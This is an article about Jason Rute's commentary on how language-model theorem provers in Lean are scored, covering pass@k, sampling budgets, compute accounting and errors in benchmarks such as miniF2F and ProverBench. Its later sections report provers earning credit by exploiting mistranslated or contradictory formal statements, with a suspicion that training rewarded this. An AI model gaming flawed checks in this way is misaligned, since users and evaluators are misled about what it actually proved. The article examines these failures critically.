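# Jason Rute's commentary on the claims made for language-model theorem provers

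## Who Jason Rute is and what a prover's pass rate measures

Jason Rute is an artificial intelligence researcher who builds programs that prove formal mathematical theorems and comments publicly on the programs other people build. People write these theorems in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant in which a computer checks proofs, and they draw on Mathlib, Lean's main library of definitions and results. Companies and university groups now train language models to write Lean proofs. They usually announce a new model with a single number, the share of a benchmark it solved, and Rute tends to respond with questions about that number.

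### From outsider to competitor

Jason Rute came to AI theorem proving from mathematical logic. When he introduced himself to the Lean community in May 2019, he described himself as a former mathematician turned data scientist and "only an interested outsider" (Rute, 2019, *AI and theorem proving*). He was nonetheless fairly well prepared. *Jason Rute CV* lists a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon on algorithmic randomness (roughly, what it means for a particular sequence of coin tosses to be random), four years at Pennsylvania State University and a data science job at CIBO Technologies, where he worked on agricultural data. He had also contributed to Flyspeck, which formally verified Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres.

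Within two years he was doing the research himself. *Proof Artifact Co-training for Theorem Proving with Language Models* (Han, Rute and colleagues, 2021) addresses the problem that humans had written too few Lean proofs to train a large model on. Its method, PACT, takes the long internal expression that Lean builds for every finished proof and turns it into small exercises, for instance by hiding one part and asking the model to fill it in. A model trained on both these exercises and human proof steps proved 48% of 3,071 library theorems held back for testing, compared with 32% for a model trained without the exercises.

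In *Parting gift of my notes* (November 2021), Rute told the forum that a new job would keep him from posting as often or as freely as before. The job was at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, where he worked on a prover for Coq, another proof assistant. *Graph2Tac* (Blaauwbroek, Olšák and colleagues, 2024), on which he was one of three joint first authors, describes the prover. A user's project is full of new definitions that are absent from any model's training data. Graph2Tac computes a representation of each new definition as it appears, which raised the share of test theorems it proved from 17.4% to 26.1%.

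As far as the public record shows, Rute works for the French company Mistral AI. In September 2025, Jiang (2025) named him in *AI for formal math researcher at Mistral AI* as a member of a new team that meant to build a state-of-the-art prover, and his Bluesky profile also lists Mistral as his employer. The company has since released two Lean models. The first came out on 16 March 2026, and Mistral AI's *Leanstral* (2026) describes it as a code agent for formal proof work. Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) announced the second on 2 July and credited it to a "Leanstral Team" without listing the members.

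Rute is not a neutral commentator. He builds the same kind of systems he questions, and both IBM and Mistral compete with companies whose results he has criticized in detail. This matters little when he asks which version of a benchmark a team used or how many attempts it allowed, because the answer doesn't depend on who asks. An opinion from him about whose model is better would deserve more suspicion.

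### The Lean Zulip

Most of his comments appear on the Lean community's Zulip, a chat forum organized by topic. Lean's *Community* page calls it "the central hub for everything Lean" and says it runs independently. Lean users moved there in February 2018, according to Zulip's *Case study*, and the regulars range from well-known professors to undergraduates. Anyone can read the popular channels without an account, and a public archive preserves the dated messages.

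Teams that release a prover have good reason to join the forum, because their likely users are there, along with the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib. Critics are there for the same reasons, so a question about a paper often reaches the person who wrote the relevant sentence. In April 2025, for example, Baksys (2025) opened the thread *Kimina Prover Preview* to discuss a new model from the non-profit Numina and the company Moonshot AI. Rute posted his first questions fifteen minutes later. That night he read in the model's paper that the team had "explicitly removed" problems from three well-known competitions, and he wondered whether the headline score of 80.7% left out the hardest third of the test. Another reader suggested that the problems had been removed from the training data. Jia Li, one of the paper's authors, confirmed this the next morning, about four hours after Rute raised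 the concern. Li apologised for the wording and said that the team had tested on all 244 problems, so Rute's worry was mistaken.

### From a formal statement to a score

Testing a prover begins with a formal statement, which is a theorem written in Lean. One statement that came up in the Kimina thread encodes a problem from the 1983 AIME, an American school competition. Given that log w / log x = 24, log w / log y = 40 and log w / log(xyz) = 12, the prover must show that log w / log z = 60. On paper this takes a few lines. Since log(xyz) is the sum of log x, log y and log z, 1/12 must equal 1/24 + 1/40 + 1/60, and it does. Students in the competition had to find the number 60, but the formal statement already contains it, so the model only has to prove that it is right.

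Kimina's proof was more than a hundred lines long. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had expected five-line proofs and was impressed. Michael Stoll, another participant, found the proof full of redundant steps and posted a much shorter version. Length and elegance don't affect the score, because any proof Lean accepts counts the same.

The model writes its proof mostly in tactics, which are short commands that Lean expands into a full logical expression. The kernel, a small core of Lean, then checks whether that expression proves the statement. Lean also has a placeholder, sorry, which lets a user leave a gap to fill later. A proof that depends on a sorry is incomplete, and Lean normally prints a warning, but an evaluation can go wrong if its software misses a hidden gap. The kernel also checks only the formal statement, not the competition problem behind it, so a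 bad translation can earn credit for the wrong theorem. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's Xena blog, makes the general point that Lean code carries an important signal, but code from an AI needs some further tests first.

Most of the formal statements in these disputes come from two benchmarks. miniF2F has 488 school and olympiad problems, half for validation and half for testing. Jesse Michael Han and Stanislas Polu, two of Rute's co-authors on PACT, created it with Kunhao Zheng. By Rute's count in the Kimina thread, 80 of the 244 test problems, including the hardest, come from the AMC 12, the AIME and the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each test problem is worth 0.4 percentage points of the score. PutnamBench is harder and consists of formalized problems from the Putnam competition for North American undergraduates. The version that Mistral used has 672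 problems, and the benchmark's maintainers keep a public leaderboard.

### What pass@k counts

A language model's output is partly random, so the same model can fail a problem on one attempt and solve it on the next. Teams therefore run the model k times on each problem and count the problem as solved if Lean accepts at least one of the k proofs. The share of problems solved this way is called pass@k.

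Suppose that a single attempt at some problem succeeds with probability p, and that the attempts are independent. All k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1%, the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts is 1 − 0.99^32, or 27.5%. With 192 attempts, the number that the Kimina team used on PutnamBench, the same model's chance rises to 85.5%.

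The effect on a whole benchmark depends on how many problems fall in this range. For example, a model might solve 100 of miniF2F's 244 test problems half the time, solve another 100 one time in a hundred, and almost never solve the remaining 44. Its expected pass@1 would be 21%, its pass@32 would be 52%, and its pass@192 would be 76%. All three figures accurately describe the same model, so a percentage without its k is not very informative, and percentages at different values of k can't be used to rank models.

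Even at a fixed k, the result depends partly on luck, since one run of 32 attempts may include a rare success that the next run misses. In the Kimina thread, Rute mentioned a remedy, which is to draw more than k samples and calculate how often a random selection of k of them would contain a correct proof. If c of n samples are correct, that fraction is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Mario Carneiro, a Lean expert, asked whether this was p-hacking, or manipulating the statistics to get a better result. It would be if a team made 284 attempts at each problem, counted every problem solved at least once, and reported the result as pass@192. Under the formula, a problem with one success in 284 attempts counts as 0.68 of a solved problem. Rute added that theorem-proving teams rarely use this method because they want the best score.

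He also called k a "really imperfect" measure of computation. Kimina used whole-proof generation, which means it wrote each complete proof without feedback from Lean along the way. A tree search builds the proof step by step, exploring several branches at once while Lean checks each step, and a team may report that entire search as pass@1. Larger models also use more computation per attempt, as do models that reason at length before they answer.

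Buzzard wrote that he did not care how many attempts a system needed, only whether it found the proof, and that he would rather know how long a proof it could find. Carneiro replied that by this criterion he could prove theorems with a random number generator. Rute's remarks about unlimited sampling support Carneiro. A model's output is a random draw from possible Lean proofs, so given endless attempts it would solve roughly every problem whose proof fits within its output limit. The 44 hopeless problems in the example above would then just need very many attempts. Buzzard wanted to know whether machines can reach difficult mathematics at all, and Carneiro what he could get done on ordinary hardware in a reasonable time, but pass@k alone is a poor measure of either.

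Rute's employer, Mistral AI, tested Leanstral 1.5 on PutnamBench with k fixed at 8, varying only how many tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) the model could produce per attempt. The model solved 44 of the 672 problems with 50,000 tokens, 244 with 200,000, 493 with a million, and 587 with four million. The same model's pass@8 therefore ranged from 7% to 87%.

### "The Last Mile"

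Rute's broader complaint is that even a well-measured score may not be worth much to someone who uses Lean. In *The Last Mile*, a talk he gave while working at IBM, he asked why hardly anyone who wrote formal proofs for a living was using AI systems that could prove 48% or more of the theorems in some formal libraries and could solve competition problems. He answered that the technology was "basically good enough" and that researchers were building the wrong sort of assistant. He labelled the talk intentionally provocative and allowed that he might be wrong about both the problems and the solutions.

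He attributed part of the trouble to inconvenience. A research group releases its record-breaking model, but installing it is so painful that most people never try. Those who do can run it on a laptop, which heats up and can prove almost nothing within a minute, or pay for a commercial model and spend $100 on the first day. He also blamed users for giving up on experimental tools very quickly.

The benchmarks did not show any of this because they did not resemble work on a new project. When researchers test on theorems from an existing library, somebody has already found the right definitions and broken the argument into lemmas, and the theorem just before the test problem may be in the training data. A person working on a new project has none of that help. Competition problems don't involve new definitions, and Rute thought that teams could game them to some degree. He added that many of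 the formal versions were mistranslated.

On an opening slide, Rute wrote, "I'm one of the worst offenders". He did not elaborate there, but his papers suggest what he might have meant. PACT's headline result is a benchmark percentage, 48%, and the talk opens with that figure. Graph2Tac is a more complicated case. The team built it into Tactician, a tool that Coq users can install, and presented it as ready for practical use, but the slides list Tactician among the tools that had not had positive feedback.

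One of Rute's proposals was a shared server that would regularly try to fill the sorrys in people's unfinished projects. Different provers would compete, and the organisers would record whether each gap was closed, how long it took and what it cost. This would still produce a score, but on problems that somebody wanted solved.

He brought the talk up again in the Kimina thread, after the long argument over pass@k, saying that "the best test is just to try it in real life." Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, had made much the same point in the thread's first reply, asking what it would take before Mathlib users could call Kimina from inside a proof.

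Mistral AI later pitched the first Leanstral in similar terms, saying it was designed for realistic repositories while other provers focused on single problems. The results for version 1.5 suggest that the gap Rute described was still wide in mid-2026. The model solved every problem in miniF2F. But on FLTEval, which Mistral drew from real contributions to the project formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem, it scored 28.9% with one attempt per task and 43.2% with eight.

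## Sampling budgets, May 2024 to April 2025

### DeepSeek-Prover's 52%

On 24 May 2024 Huajian Xin told the Lean Zulip that a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had proved 52% of miniF2F (Xin 2024, *DeepSeek-Prover*). The model was fairly small, with seven billion parameters, and wrote whole proofs. DeepSeek had trained it on eight million formal statements with proofs, made by having a model translate competition problems into Lean and then try to prove the translations.

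Rute called it exciting work and brought up the cost 39 minutes later. *DeepSeek-Prover* (2024), the paper behind the announcement, lists scores for the same 244 test problems: 30.0% with one attempt, 46.3% with either 64 or 128, 48.8% with 8,192, and 50.0% with 65,536. The 52.0% is in a row labelled "cumulative", which the paper does not define.

Rute did not object in principle to pooling results. In most of machine learning, people who combine several models have to average their answers or take a vote, because nobody knows which answer is right. In theorem proving, Lean checks every proof, so a team can keep any success from any run. But Rute worried about how far people could take this. He recalled a claim by Josef Urban, a researcher in automated reasoning, that automatic methods could prove about 80% of Mizar, an older library of formal mathematics, and said that the figure pooled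 every method ever tried. (He later corrected it to 75%, and his Graph2Tac co-author Lasse Blaauwbroek added that even this relied on humans picking out the relevant earlier theorems. Without that help, the figure was 58%.) The 25 solvers that Rute and his co-authors tested for Graph2Tac together proved 50% of the test theorems, almost twice the share of the best single solver, but running them all took 25 times the computation.

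When he asked how much computation lay behind the 52%, Xin answered that the figure combined all the evaluations the team had run. That still left it unclear what "all" covered, and on 30 May Rute listed four possible meanings:

1. every run of the final model, from 64 attempts up to 65,536;
2. 128 attempts by the model at each stage of its training (this was his guess);
3. every attempt made during a training process that included the miniF2F problems themselves;
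4. every attempt by any version of the model that appears in the paper.

Xin replied that it was Rute's "third guess", but then described the fourth, which merges all attempts by any version of DeepSeek-Prover. The third meaning would have been a serious problem, because the model would have tried the test problems repeatedly and trained on any proofs it found, so its final score would have included problems it had practised on. *Hypertree Proof Search*, an earlier system from Meta, used "cumulative" in this third sense for its score on miniF2F's validation half. Xin wrote that DeepSeek had also trained on the validation half, where its cumulative score was 60.2%, but not on the test half. Rute evidently understood the answer in the fourth sense, since he replied about the different versions of the model and did not mention training on test problems.

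He had also noticed that 46.3% appeared twice in the paper and asked whether this was a typo. It was, and the score at 64 attempts should have been 45.5%, or 111 problems instead of 113. The difference is tiny, but the wrong number was in the paper's abstract.

### What the extra attempts cost

Xin reported that the team could make 32 attempts at every miniF2F problem in 34 minutes, or under five seconds per problem, on two servers with eight Nvidia A100 graphics processors (GPUs) each. Rute described this as "40 GPU-seconds per theorem" and considered it quite reasonable. But five seconds on sixteen GPUs is 80 GPU-seconds, so he seems to have counted only one server. A few days later he described the hardware as "two (good) GPUs", when there were sixteen. Neither error changes his judgment of the 32-attempt runs, which used little compute by the standards of the field.

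Making 65,536 attempts at a theorem means repeating the 32-attempt run 2,048 times. At five seconds per run, this takes 10,240 seconds, or about 2.8 hours. Rute's own estimate was "something like 3 hours". With all sixteen GPUs working, that is about 45 GPU-hours for one school competition problem. The whole test set would take about four weeks on DeepSeek's two servers, or perhaps half that if the team stopped working on a problem once it had a proof.

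Increasing the sampling budget added few solved problems. The paper's percentages correspond to 113 problems solved with 128 attempts, 119 with 8,192 and 122 with 65,536. Over those nine doublings, each doubling added one problem on average, and the last required 32,768 extra attempts at every problem still unsolved. Xin acknowledged this, saying that the result at 128 was already good and that further samples added little for the computation they required.

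This pattern, a roughly constant gain for each doubling, is called log-linear scaling. Rute had seen it in his own work, and his rule of thumb was that the number of theorems proved grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of *diverse* attempts. Diversity can come from random sampling or from using differently trained models, and he expected the second to be more effective. He counted fifteen versions of DeepSeek-Prover in the paper's side experiments. He predicted that 128 attempts by each, 1,920 in all, would prove more theorems than 8,192 attempts by the final model, and he did not think combining them would necessarily be cheating.

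DeepSeek did not publish that comparison, but the cumulative score of 52% is some indirect evidence. It equals 127 problems, so all the other runs and versions together added five to the 122 that the final model solved with 65,536 attempts. At one more problem per doubling, the final model would have needed about two million attempts to solve five more by itself, and most of the other versions had made only 128 attempts each. Rute was therefore probably right about diversity. Pooling the results also makes the 52% harder to interpret, because no single model achieved it and no user could easily reproduce it.

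Xin defended the cumulative figure as an approximation of "pass@infinity", the score a model would reach with unlimited attempts. Rute didn't think this made sense. He argued, as he later did in the Kimina thread, that with enough attempts a model should prove nearly everything whose proof is short enough for it to write out, so the limit should be close to 100%, far above 52%. (A few miniF2F statements were false as written and so can't be proved.) Rute was right about the limit, but it has little practical meaning. If DeepSeek-Prover had kept gaining one problem per doubling, proving the remaining 122 would have taken more than 10^41 attempts per problem.

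Rute also suspected that the team had chosen such a huge k "possibly just so they can claim state of the art", and added a frowning face. The paper's comparison table gives some reason to doubt this, because the larger runs made the record more impressive but weren't needed to beat the systems listed. The best earlier test score was 41.0%, from *Hypertree Proof Search*, and DeepSeek-Prover beat that with 64 attempts, even after its score was corrected to 45.5%.

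He viewed the paper favourably overall. He had considered whole-proof generation an ambitious idea that had not worked very well, but he now believed it could rival tree search, particularly since calling a large model at every step of a search is slow. He wrote that the method was "starting to become practical". He was also impressed by how the team filtered out bad translations, for example by trying to prove each statement and its negation at the same time. If the translator, as well as the prover, was learning from the results, which he assumed but was not sure of, he thought this might be the closest anyone had come to a system that teaches itself mathematics from ordinary text.

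Xin offered to clarify the two kinds of score in a revision. The abstract of a later workshop version, *Advancing Theorem Proving in LLMs through Large-Scale Synthetic Data*, gives 50%, which matches the single run of 65,536 attempts. It no longer mentions 52%, the number Rute had found hardest to interpret. There is no record of whether his questions prompted the change.

### InternLM and the first Goedel-Prover

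Rute had little to say about the next few records. He did not post in the July 2024 thread *InternLM-Step-Prover and Lean-Github* (InternLM-Math, 2024), which announced a tree-search prover, or in the February 2025 thread *Goedel-Prover* (Eugene, 2025), about a model from Sanjeev Arora's group. Between those two threads, *InternLM2.5-StepProver* (Wu, 2024) reported 65.9% on miniF2F, and Rute's only comment there was about how models search. Wu had explained that showing the model its earlier steps stopped it from looping. Rute said that PACT, which was given only the current proof state, would sometimes swap the two sides of an expression and then swap them back.

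Eric Wieser, a regular on the forum, found that InternLM's training data included Compfiles, a public collection of formalized olympiad problems that probably overlapped with miniF2F. The team confirmed that it had left Compfiles in because olympiad solutions in Lean were scarce, but added that Compfiles had no solution to the 1983 olympiad problem it was proudest of solving. In October Heather Macbeth pointed out that InternLM's supposed record on PutnamBench, 6 problems out of 640, was one short of the existing record of 7. In the Goedel-Prover thread, people mostly wanted the training code.

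Nobody in these threads asked about sampling budgets, although these differed greatly between models with similar scores. InternLM2.5-StepProver scored 65.9% with a budget of up to 4.9 million model calls per problem, while Goedel-Prover, a whole-proof model of the same size, scored 64.7% with 25,600. Rute commented only on papers that caught his interest, so his comments on DeepSeek-Prover and Kimina are not part of a systematic audit.

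### Kimina-Prover and the number 192

Kimina-Prover Preview, in April 2025, was a much bigger jump. It had 72 billion parameters, ten times as many as its main rivals, and it reasoned at length in a mixture of English and Lean before writing its final proof. Baksys and colleagues reported the following scores on miniF2F:

| Attempts per problem | Score | Gain per doubling since the row above |
|---|---|---|
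| 1 | 52.9% | – |
| 8 | 65.2% | 4.1 points |
| 32 | 68.9% | 1.8 points |
| 1,024 | 77.9% | 1.8 points |
| 8,192 | 80.7% | 1.0 point |

Kimina thus solved more problems with one attempt at each than DeepSeek had with all its attempts eleven months earlier. Kimina's headline result was the 80.7%, and Rute told the thread that everyone makes k as high as they can to get a record. He described Kimina's results as log-linear, which is fair for the middle of the table, but the gains shrink towards the end, as they have to when a model is running out of problems it can solve.

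The sentence that caused Rute's mistaken worry about the test set was soon changed. About ten hours after Jia Li confirmed that the team had tested on all 244 problems, Baksys and colleagues formally posted the paper, in which the sentence now says that the removed problems came from the "training set".

On 16 April Mert Ünsal, another Kimina author, announced that Kimina had also set a record on PutnamBench by solving 10 problems, about 1.5% of the benchmark, at pass@192. Rute thought 192 was a strange number and suggested that the team might have picked a value "just high enough to get SoTA" (state of the art). Half an hour later Ünsal, who had run the test, explained the number. The team had very little computing time left, so Ünsal first tried 64 attempts per problem and solved 9. Ünsal then ran 128 more per problem to beat the record by a better margin, solved 10 in total, and reported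 all 192 attempts.

Rute's guess was partly right. The team's wish for a record determined how long the test ran, but the team had not searched for the smallest k that would set one, since Ünsal's account implies that 9 solutions were already enough. The second batch had solved 10 problems by itself, so the team could have discarded the first 64 attempts and announced a more flattering result at pass@128.

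Carneiro had raised his question about p-hacking before Ünsal explained the number. An example shows why the estimator 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) doesn't inflate a score. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a problem, one succeeds, and we want its pass@2. There are six ways to choose two of the four attempts, and three of them leave out the success, so the problem counts as 1 − 3/6, or half a solved problem. A team that made only two attempts would have recorded 0 or 1 by luck, and over many such problems it would also average a half. The extra attempts make the estimate less variable but don't raise it on average.

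The same arithmetic applies to Ünsal's test. If exactly one of the 192 attempts solved the tenth problem, that problem would count as a third of a solution at pass@64, because a random choice of 64 attempts out of 192 includes the successful one a third of the time. At pass@192 it would count in full, because all the attempts are included. Ünsal counted every success in 192 attempts and called the result pass@192, so Carneiro's objection doesn't apply.

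*FATE* (2025), a set of benchmarks in abstract algebra, applies the estimator to 64 attempts per problem and reports scores at 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64. On the easiest of its three levels, a 72-billion-parameter Kimina model rises from 10.5% to 36.0%, gaining between 3.5 and 4.8 points with each doubling. This growth is nearly log-linear and supports Rute's rule better than Kimina's own miniF2F scores do. The same model reaches only 2.0% with 64 attempts at the middle level, and no model solved any problem at the hardest.

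### Counting computation

Buzzard cared about the length of the proofs a system could find, but Carneiro wanted teams to report something neutral and "harder to hack", such as FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs. Buzzard said the real question was how well the methods scale, and Carneiro answered that the money and time spent *are* the measure of how they scale.

Buzzard replied that monkeys at typewriters scale exponentially badly with the length of the proof, and that he meant this exponential by scaling, regardless of the total spent. Carneiro answered that every proposed method is exponential and that they differ only in the base and the constant. For example, a model that needs 10% more attempts for each extra line of proof would reach about 95 lines with 8,192 attempts, and a thousand times as many attempts would add only about 72 more lines. A better model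 that needs 5% more attempts per line would reach about 185 lines with the original 8,192. The improvement in the base is the interesting discovery, and a team can partly hide the lack of one by spending heavily on a weaker model. Length alone therefore can't settle Buzzard's question, because working out the base also requires knowing how many attempts the proof took. Length is also an imperfect sign of difficulty. Ünsal mentioned that Kimina sometimes produced long proofs by brute enumeration, for instance by checking every integer up to 68 to show that 69 was the smallest with some property.

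Rute's more modest suggestion was to write a budget as a product of model calls. He liked the way the DeepSeek-Prover paper did this, and other teams had copied it. *REAL-Prover* (2025) defines the usual version for tree search as K × W × N, where K is the number of separate searches, W is the number of next steps the model suggests at each point, and N is the maximum number of points one search may explore. Written this way, the budgets behind the records of early 2025 differ greatly. Two other tree-search systems, HunyuanProver and BFS-Prover, are included for comparison.

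| System | Budget per problem | Most model calls | miniF2F test |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2.5-StepProver | 256 × 32 × 600 | 4,915,200 steps | 65.9% |
| HunyuanProver | 600 × 8 × 400 | 1,920,000 steps | 68.4% |
| BFS-Prover | 2,048 × 2 × 600 | 2,457,600 steps | 70.8% |
| Goedel-Prover | 25,600 | 25,600 whole proofs | 64.7% |
| Kimina-Prover Preview | 8,192 | 8,192 whole proofs | 80.7% |

Kimina appears to be by far the most efficient, and its authors stressed how few samples it needed. But a call to a tree-search model produces one step, perhaps a single line, while a call to Kimina produces a complete proof and all the reasoning before it. Xin had made a similar point to Rute in 2024, saying that counting passes is unfair to whole-proof models and counting model calls is unfair to tree search. Rute accepted that the product was "still not perfect", because a call to some models takes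 much more compute than a call to others.

*FATE* comes closer to what Carneiro asked for by estimating computation as the size of the model, times the average number of tokens it writes per attempt, times the number of attempts. By the end of its training, Kimina was writing about 10,000 tokens per attempt, so 8,192 attempts come to about 82 million tokens from a model with 72 billion parameters. If InternLM's steps averaged 30 tokens, which is only a guess, its full budget would be 147 million tokens from a model with 7 billion parameters. On those assumptions, Kimina's record of 80.7% took about six times as much computation as InternLM's result, with one six-hundredth of the calls. Kimina was more efficient, but the evidence for that is its score of 68.9% with 32 attempts, which took a small fraction of InternLM's computation.

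Since then, better models have raised scores on this benchmark far more than bigger budgets have. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) lists the 32-billion-parameter version of Goedel-Prover-V2 at 88.1% with 32 attempts and 92.2% with 8,192. The model's score with 32 attempts is more than seven points above Kimina Preview's with 8,192, although corrections to the benchmark may account for part of the gap.

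On harder problems the budget still matters a great deal, and teams don't always record it. *Hilbert* (2025) describes a system in which a general-purpose language model plans a proof and a specialized prover fills in the pieces. For its main PutnamBench result, the team retried problems many times without tracking the computation. The team later reran the benchmark with one attempt per problem, counting every model call and token, and solved 55.9% of the problems. Even a single attempt could involve many calls to both models, and the hardest problems took several orders of magnitude more tokens than those in miniF2F.

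## Faulty benchmark problems, 2024 and 2025

Even with a known sampling budget, a score means little if the formal statements don't match the original problems. A bad translation can raise or lower the score. Nobody can prove a false statement, so it counts as a failure for every model. A statement whose hypotheses contradict each other is vacuously true, because anything follows from a contradiction, so a model that finds the contradiction gets credit without doing the intended mathematics. A translation can also drop part of a problem and leave a statement that is true but easier to prove.

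### Two "IMO" problems

The 2024 DeepSeek-Prover paper showed two proofs of problems from FIMO, a collection of formalized candidates for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Eleven minutes after Xin announced the paper in the thread *DeepSeek-Prover*, Kim Morrison replied that one of the formal statements did not match its problem. The original problem, from 2016, is to prove that for every positive integer n there is a fraction a/b between √n and √(n+1) whose denominator is at most √n + 1. For n = 2, the fraction 3/2 works, since √2 is about 1.41 and √3 about 1.73. The formal version used Lean's whole-number square root, which rounds down, so for n = 2 both limits become 1 and the fraction 1/1 satisfies the statement. DeepSeek-Prover's proof relied on this rounding for every n, taking a to be the rounded root and b to be 1.

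The other problem, from 2009, was about positive integers, but the formal statement also allowed zero. Morrison and the mathematician Sébastien Gouëzel noticed that the proof depended on this. Thomas Zhu, who found the two errors independently later that day, explained that setting one variable to zero made the answer immediate. Zhu called both results false positives, though he found it impressive that a model could find and exploit such bugs.

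Xin acknowledged that FIMO contained errors and instead offered proofs of five IMO problems from miniF2F, saying the community had inspected these more. These problems were better, but not all were complete. One was only the second half of a two-part problem from 1964. Another, from 1983, originally asks for a proof of an inequality and the cases where equality holds. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) points out that the formal version omits the second task. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) also identifies at least three IMO problems in miniF2F whose formal statements were weaker than the originals or did not match them.

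Morrison asked researchers not to say they had solved an IMO problem when they meant "we solve a broken problem from a poorly maintained database". Xin promised to update the paper immediately. Six days later, Rute wrote that any benchmark containing old IMO problems invites overclaiming. He advised teams to talk to someone associated with the IMO, or to Joseph Myers, who formalizes IMO problems in Lean, before announcing that an AI had solved one.

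This advice would have taken little time to follow, given how quickly Morrison had found the first error. An expert could also have raised a subtler issue that Myers mentioned in the thread. When an IMO problem asks contestants to determine something, FIMO supplies the answer, and the collection includes only problems that a machine was able to translate. Even a correct proof of a correct FIMO statement may therefore demonstrate less than a contestant has to.

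### Solutions already in public

Rute called DeepSeek's work exciting, but in the same message he worried that the miniF2F problems were "compromised". David Renshaw had been posting Lean proofs of most of them, and ordinary written solutions had been on the internet for years. A language model trained on that material might remember a solution instead of finding one. Rute had no good remedy. Results on a new benchmark could not be compared with those of older systems such as PACT and *Hypertree Proof Search*, because their teams had abandoned them and nobody could run them on new problems.

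*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that in 2025 Yousefzadeh and Cao published Lean proofs of the 14 IMO problems in the test half of miniF2F. When a forum user tried to work out a proof of another miniF2F problem in public that May, Mert Ünsal of the Kimina team pointed out that a large enough model might later memorize the proof.

It is hard to tell how much this has raised scores. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, found a hint of contamination in models that translate problems into Lean. After they corrected the benchmark, the accuracy of Kimina's specialized translator on the test half fell from 88.1% to 79.5%, while that of OpenAI's general-purpose o4-mini rose from 46.3% to 51.6%. This may mean the specialized model had seen the old statements, but the corrections also changed the problems,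 and translating a problem is a different skill from proving it. The *Pythagoras-Prover* team addressed the issue more directly by building a second test set from altered versions of miniF2F's test problems, so that a memorized proof may no longer work.

### ProverBench

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) introduced a model and a benchmark, ProverBench, on 30 April 2025. The benchmark has 325 problems, 15 from recent AIME competitions and the rest from textbooks and tutorials. That evening, Rute complained in *ProverBench* (2025) that the team had not explained in the paper how it checked the problems. He had not yet looked at them but feared they would be full of errors, like those in most other recent benchmarks.

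He found one in less than two hours. The problem concerns a polynomial P of degree n that equals 0 at the even numbers from 0 to n and 1 at the odd ones. According to the problem, P(n+1) equals 1 for even n and 0 for odd n. But for n = 1, the conditions P(0) = 0 and P(1) = 1 force P(x) = x, so P(2) is 2, not 0. The claim is false in English, so a faithful formal translation would also be false. Zhu added that the formal version didn't mention the degree.

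Rute's second find was a calculus problem with a "+ C" in it. In a textbook, C stands for some unspecified constant, but the Lean version makes it a variable that can take any value. For the theorem to hold, two particular functions would have to differ by every constant at once, which is impossible. Alex Meiburg, another participant, found a statement about the derivative of eˣ at x = e that left the letter e undefined. By default, Lean turns an undeclared symbol like this into a variable that can take any value. The statement was true by accident, because the formula holds at every real number. Zhu urged everyone to switch this feature off when a language model writes the statements.

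Meiburg also found that about a third of the files declared axioms, which are assumptions that Lean accepts without proof. One problem is to find a formula for a linear function T on pairs of integers, given that T(1, 0) = 3 and T(0, 1) = −5. The file states these two values as axioms that apply to *every* linear function on pairs of integers, including the one that sends everything to zero, so the first axiom implies that 0 = 3. Eric Wieser posted a one-line proof of a contradiction from that axiom, and a model can use the contradiction to prove any theorem in the file.

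Not every axiom was this harmful. Zhu noticed that some came from multi-part problems, where the file assumed the result of part (a) in order to state part (b). Sabbir Rahman replied that an ordinary hypothesis would have worked. An axiom check, which lists the axioms a finished theorem depends on, would expose a proof that exploited the contradictory axiom about T. But if it allowed only Lean's three standard axioms, it would also reject a legitimate proof of part (b) that used the axiom for part (a).

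Rute warned that DeepSeek's model might have "solved" some of the vacuous problems, which would have inflated its ProverBench score. Nobody could check this at the time because DeepSeek had not released those proofs. The many false problems would have lowered the score. Niels Voss checked three consecutive number theory problems and found all three faulty. One gave a rule for primes that are 1 or 3 more than a multiple of 4, and its formal version failed for the prime 2, which is neither.

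The errors surprised Rute, because DeepSeek's 2024 paper had described automatic tests for false and vacuous translations. In *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a thread that Andy Jiang (2025) had opened, Rute asked a participant who was contacting the team to pass the mistakes on. On 5 May, in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, Rute (2025) set out how to repair the benchmark. He wanted the team to check whether every problem, not just those people had reported, was true in English and still true in Lean. He listed common traps, such as division by zero, subtraction of natural numbers (in Lean, 2 − 3 is 0) and numbers that must be different although the problem doesn't state it. He also suggested running DeepSeek's prover on the problems to search for contradictions and disproofs, and writing private proofs of the trickier ones.

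DeepSeek does not appear to have made these repairs. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on the released ProverBench for their June 2026 paper and still recorded 199 findings of declared axioms and five counterexamples. Their axiom checker also flags harmless axioms, so the 199 findings are not a count of worthless problems, but they agree well with what Meiburg saw a year earlier. The paper also describes a problem whose source text gives the solutions of an equation with two variables swapped, an error that no check of the Lean code alone would reveal.

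### The exponent in mathd_algebra_275

The ProverBench discussion soon turned to miniF2F, where Zhu had found a vacuous problem, mathd_algebra_275, that both the Kimina and DeepSeek teams had missed. Students must find the fourth root of 11 raised to the power 6x + 2, given that the same root raised to the power 3x − 3 equals 1/5. Since 6x + 2 = 2(3x − 3) + 8, the answer is (1/5)² × 11², or 121/25.

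The fourth root appears in the formal statement as 11^(1/4). As Gouëzel explained, Lean treats this 1/4 as natural-number division, which discards the remainder and gives 0. The supposed fourth root is then 11⁰, or 1, and every power of it is also 1. The hypothesis therefore reduces to the false equation 1 = 1/5, so a single simplification command can finish the proof.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved the theorem by deriving this contradiction, and Kimina-Prover did not solve it. The bad exponent gave DeepSeek an advantage of one problem, or 0.4 percentage points. Zhu suspected that the model had learned during training to recognize and exploit faulty statements. That is plausible, since training rewards any proof Lean accepts, but one example can't establish it. The model may have found the contradiction just by simplifying the hypotheses, which is a normal way to begin a proof.

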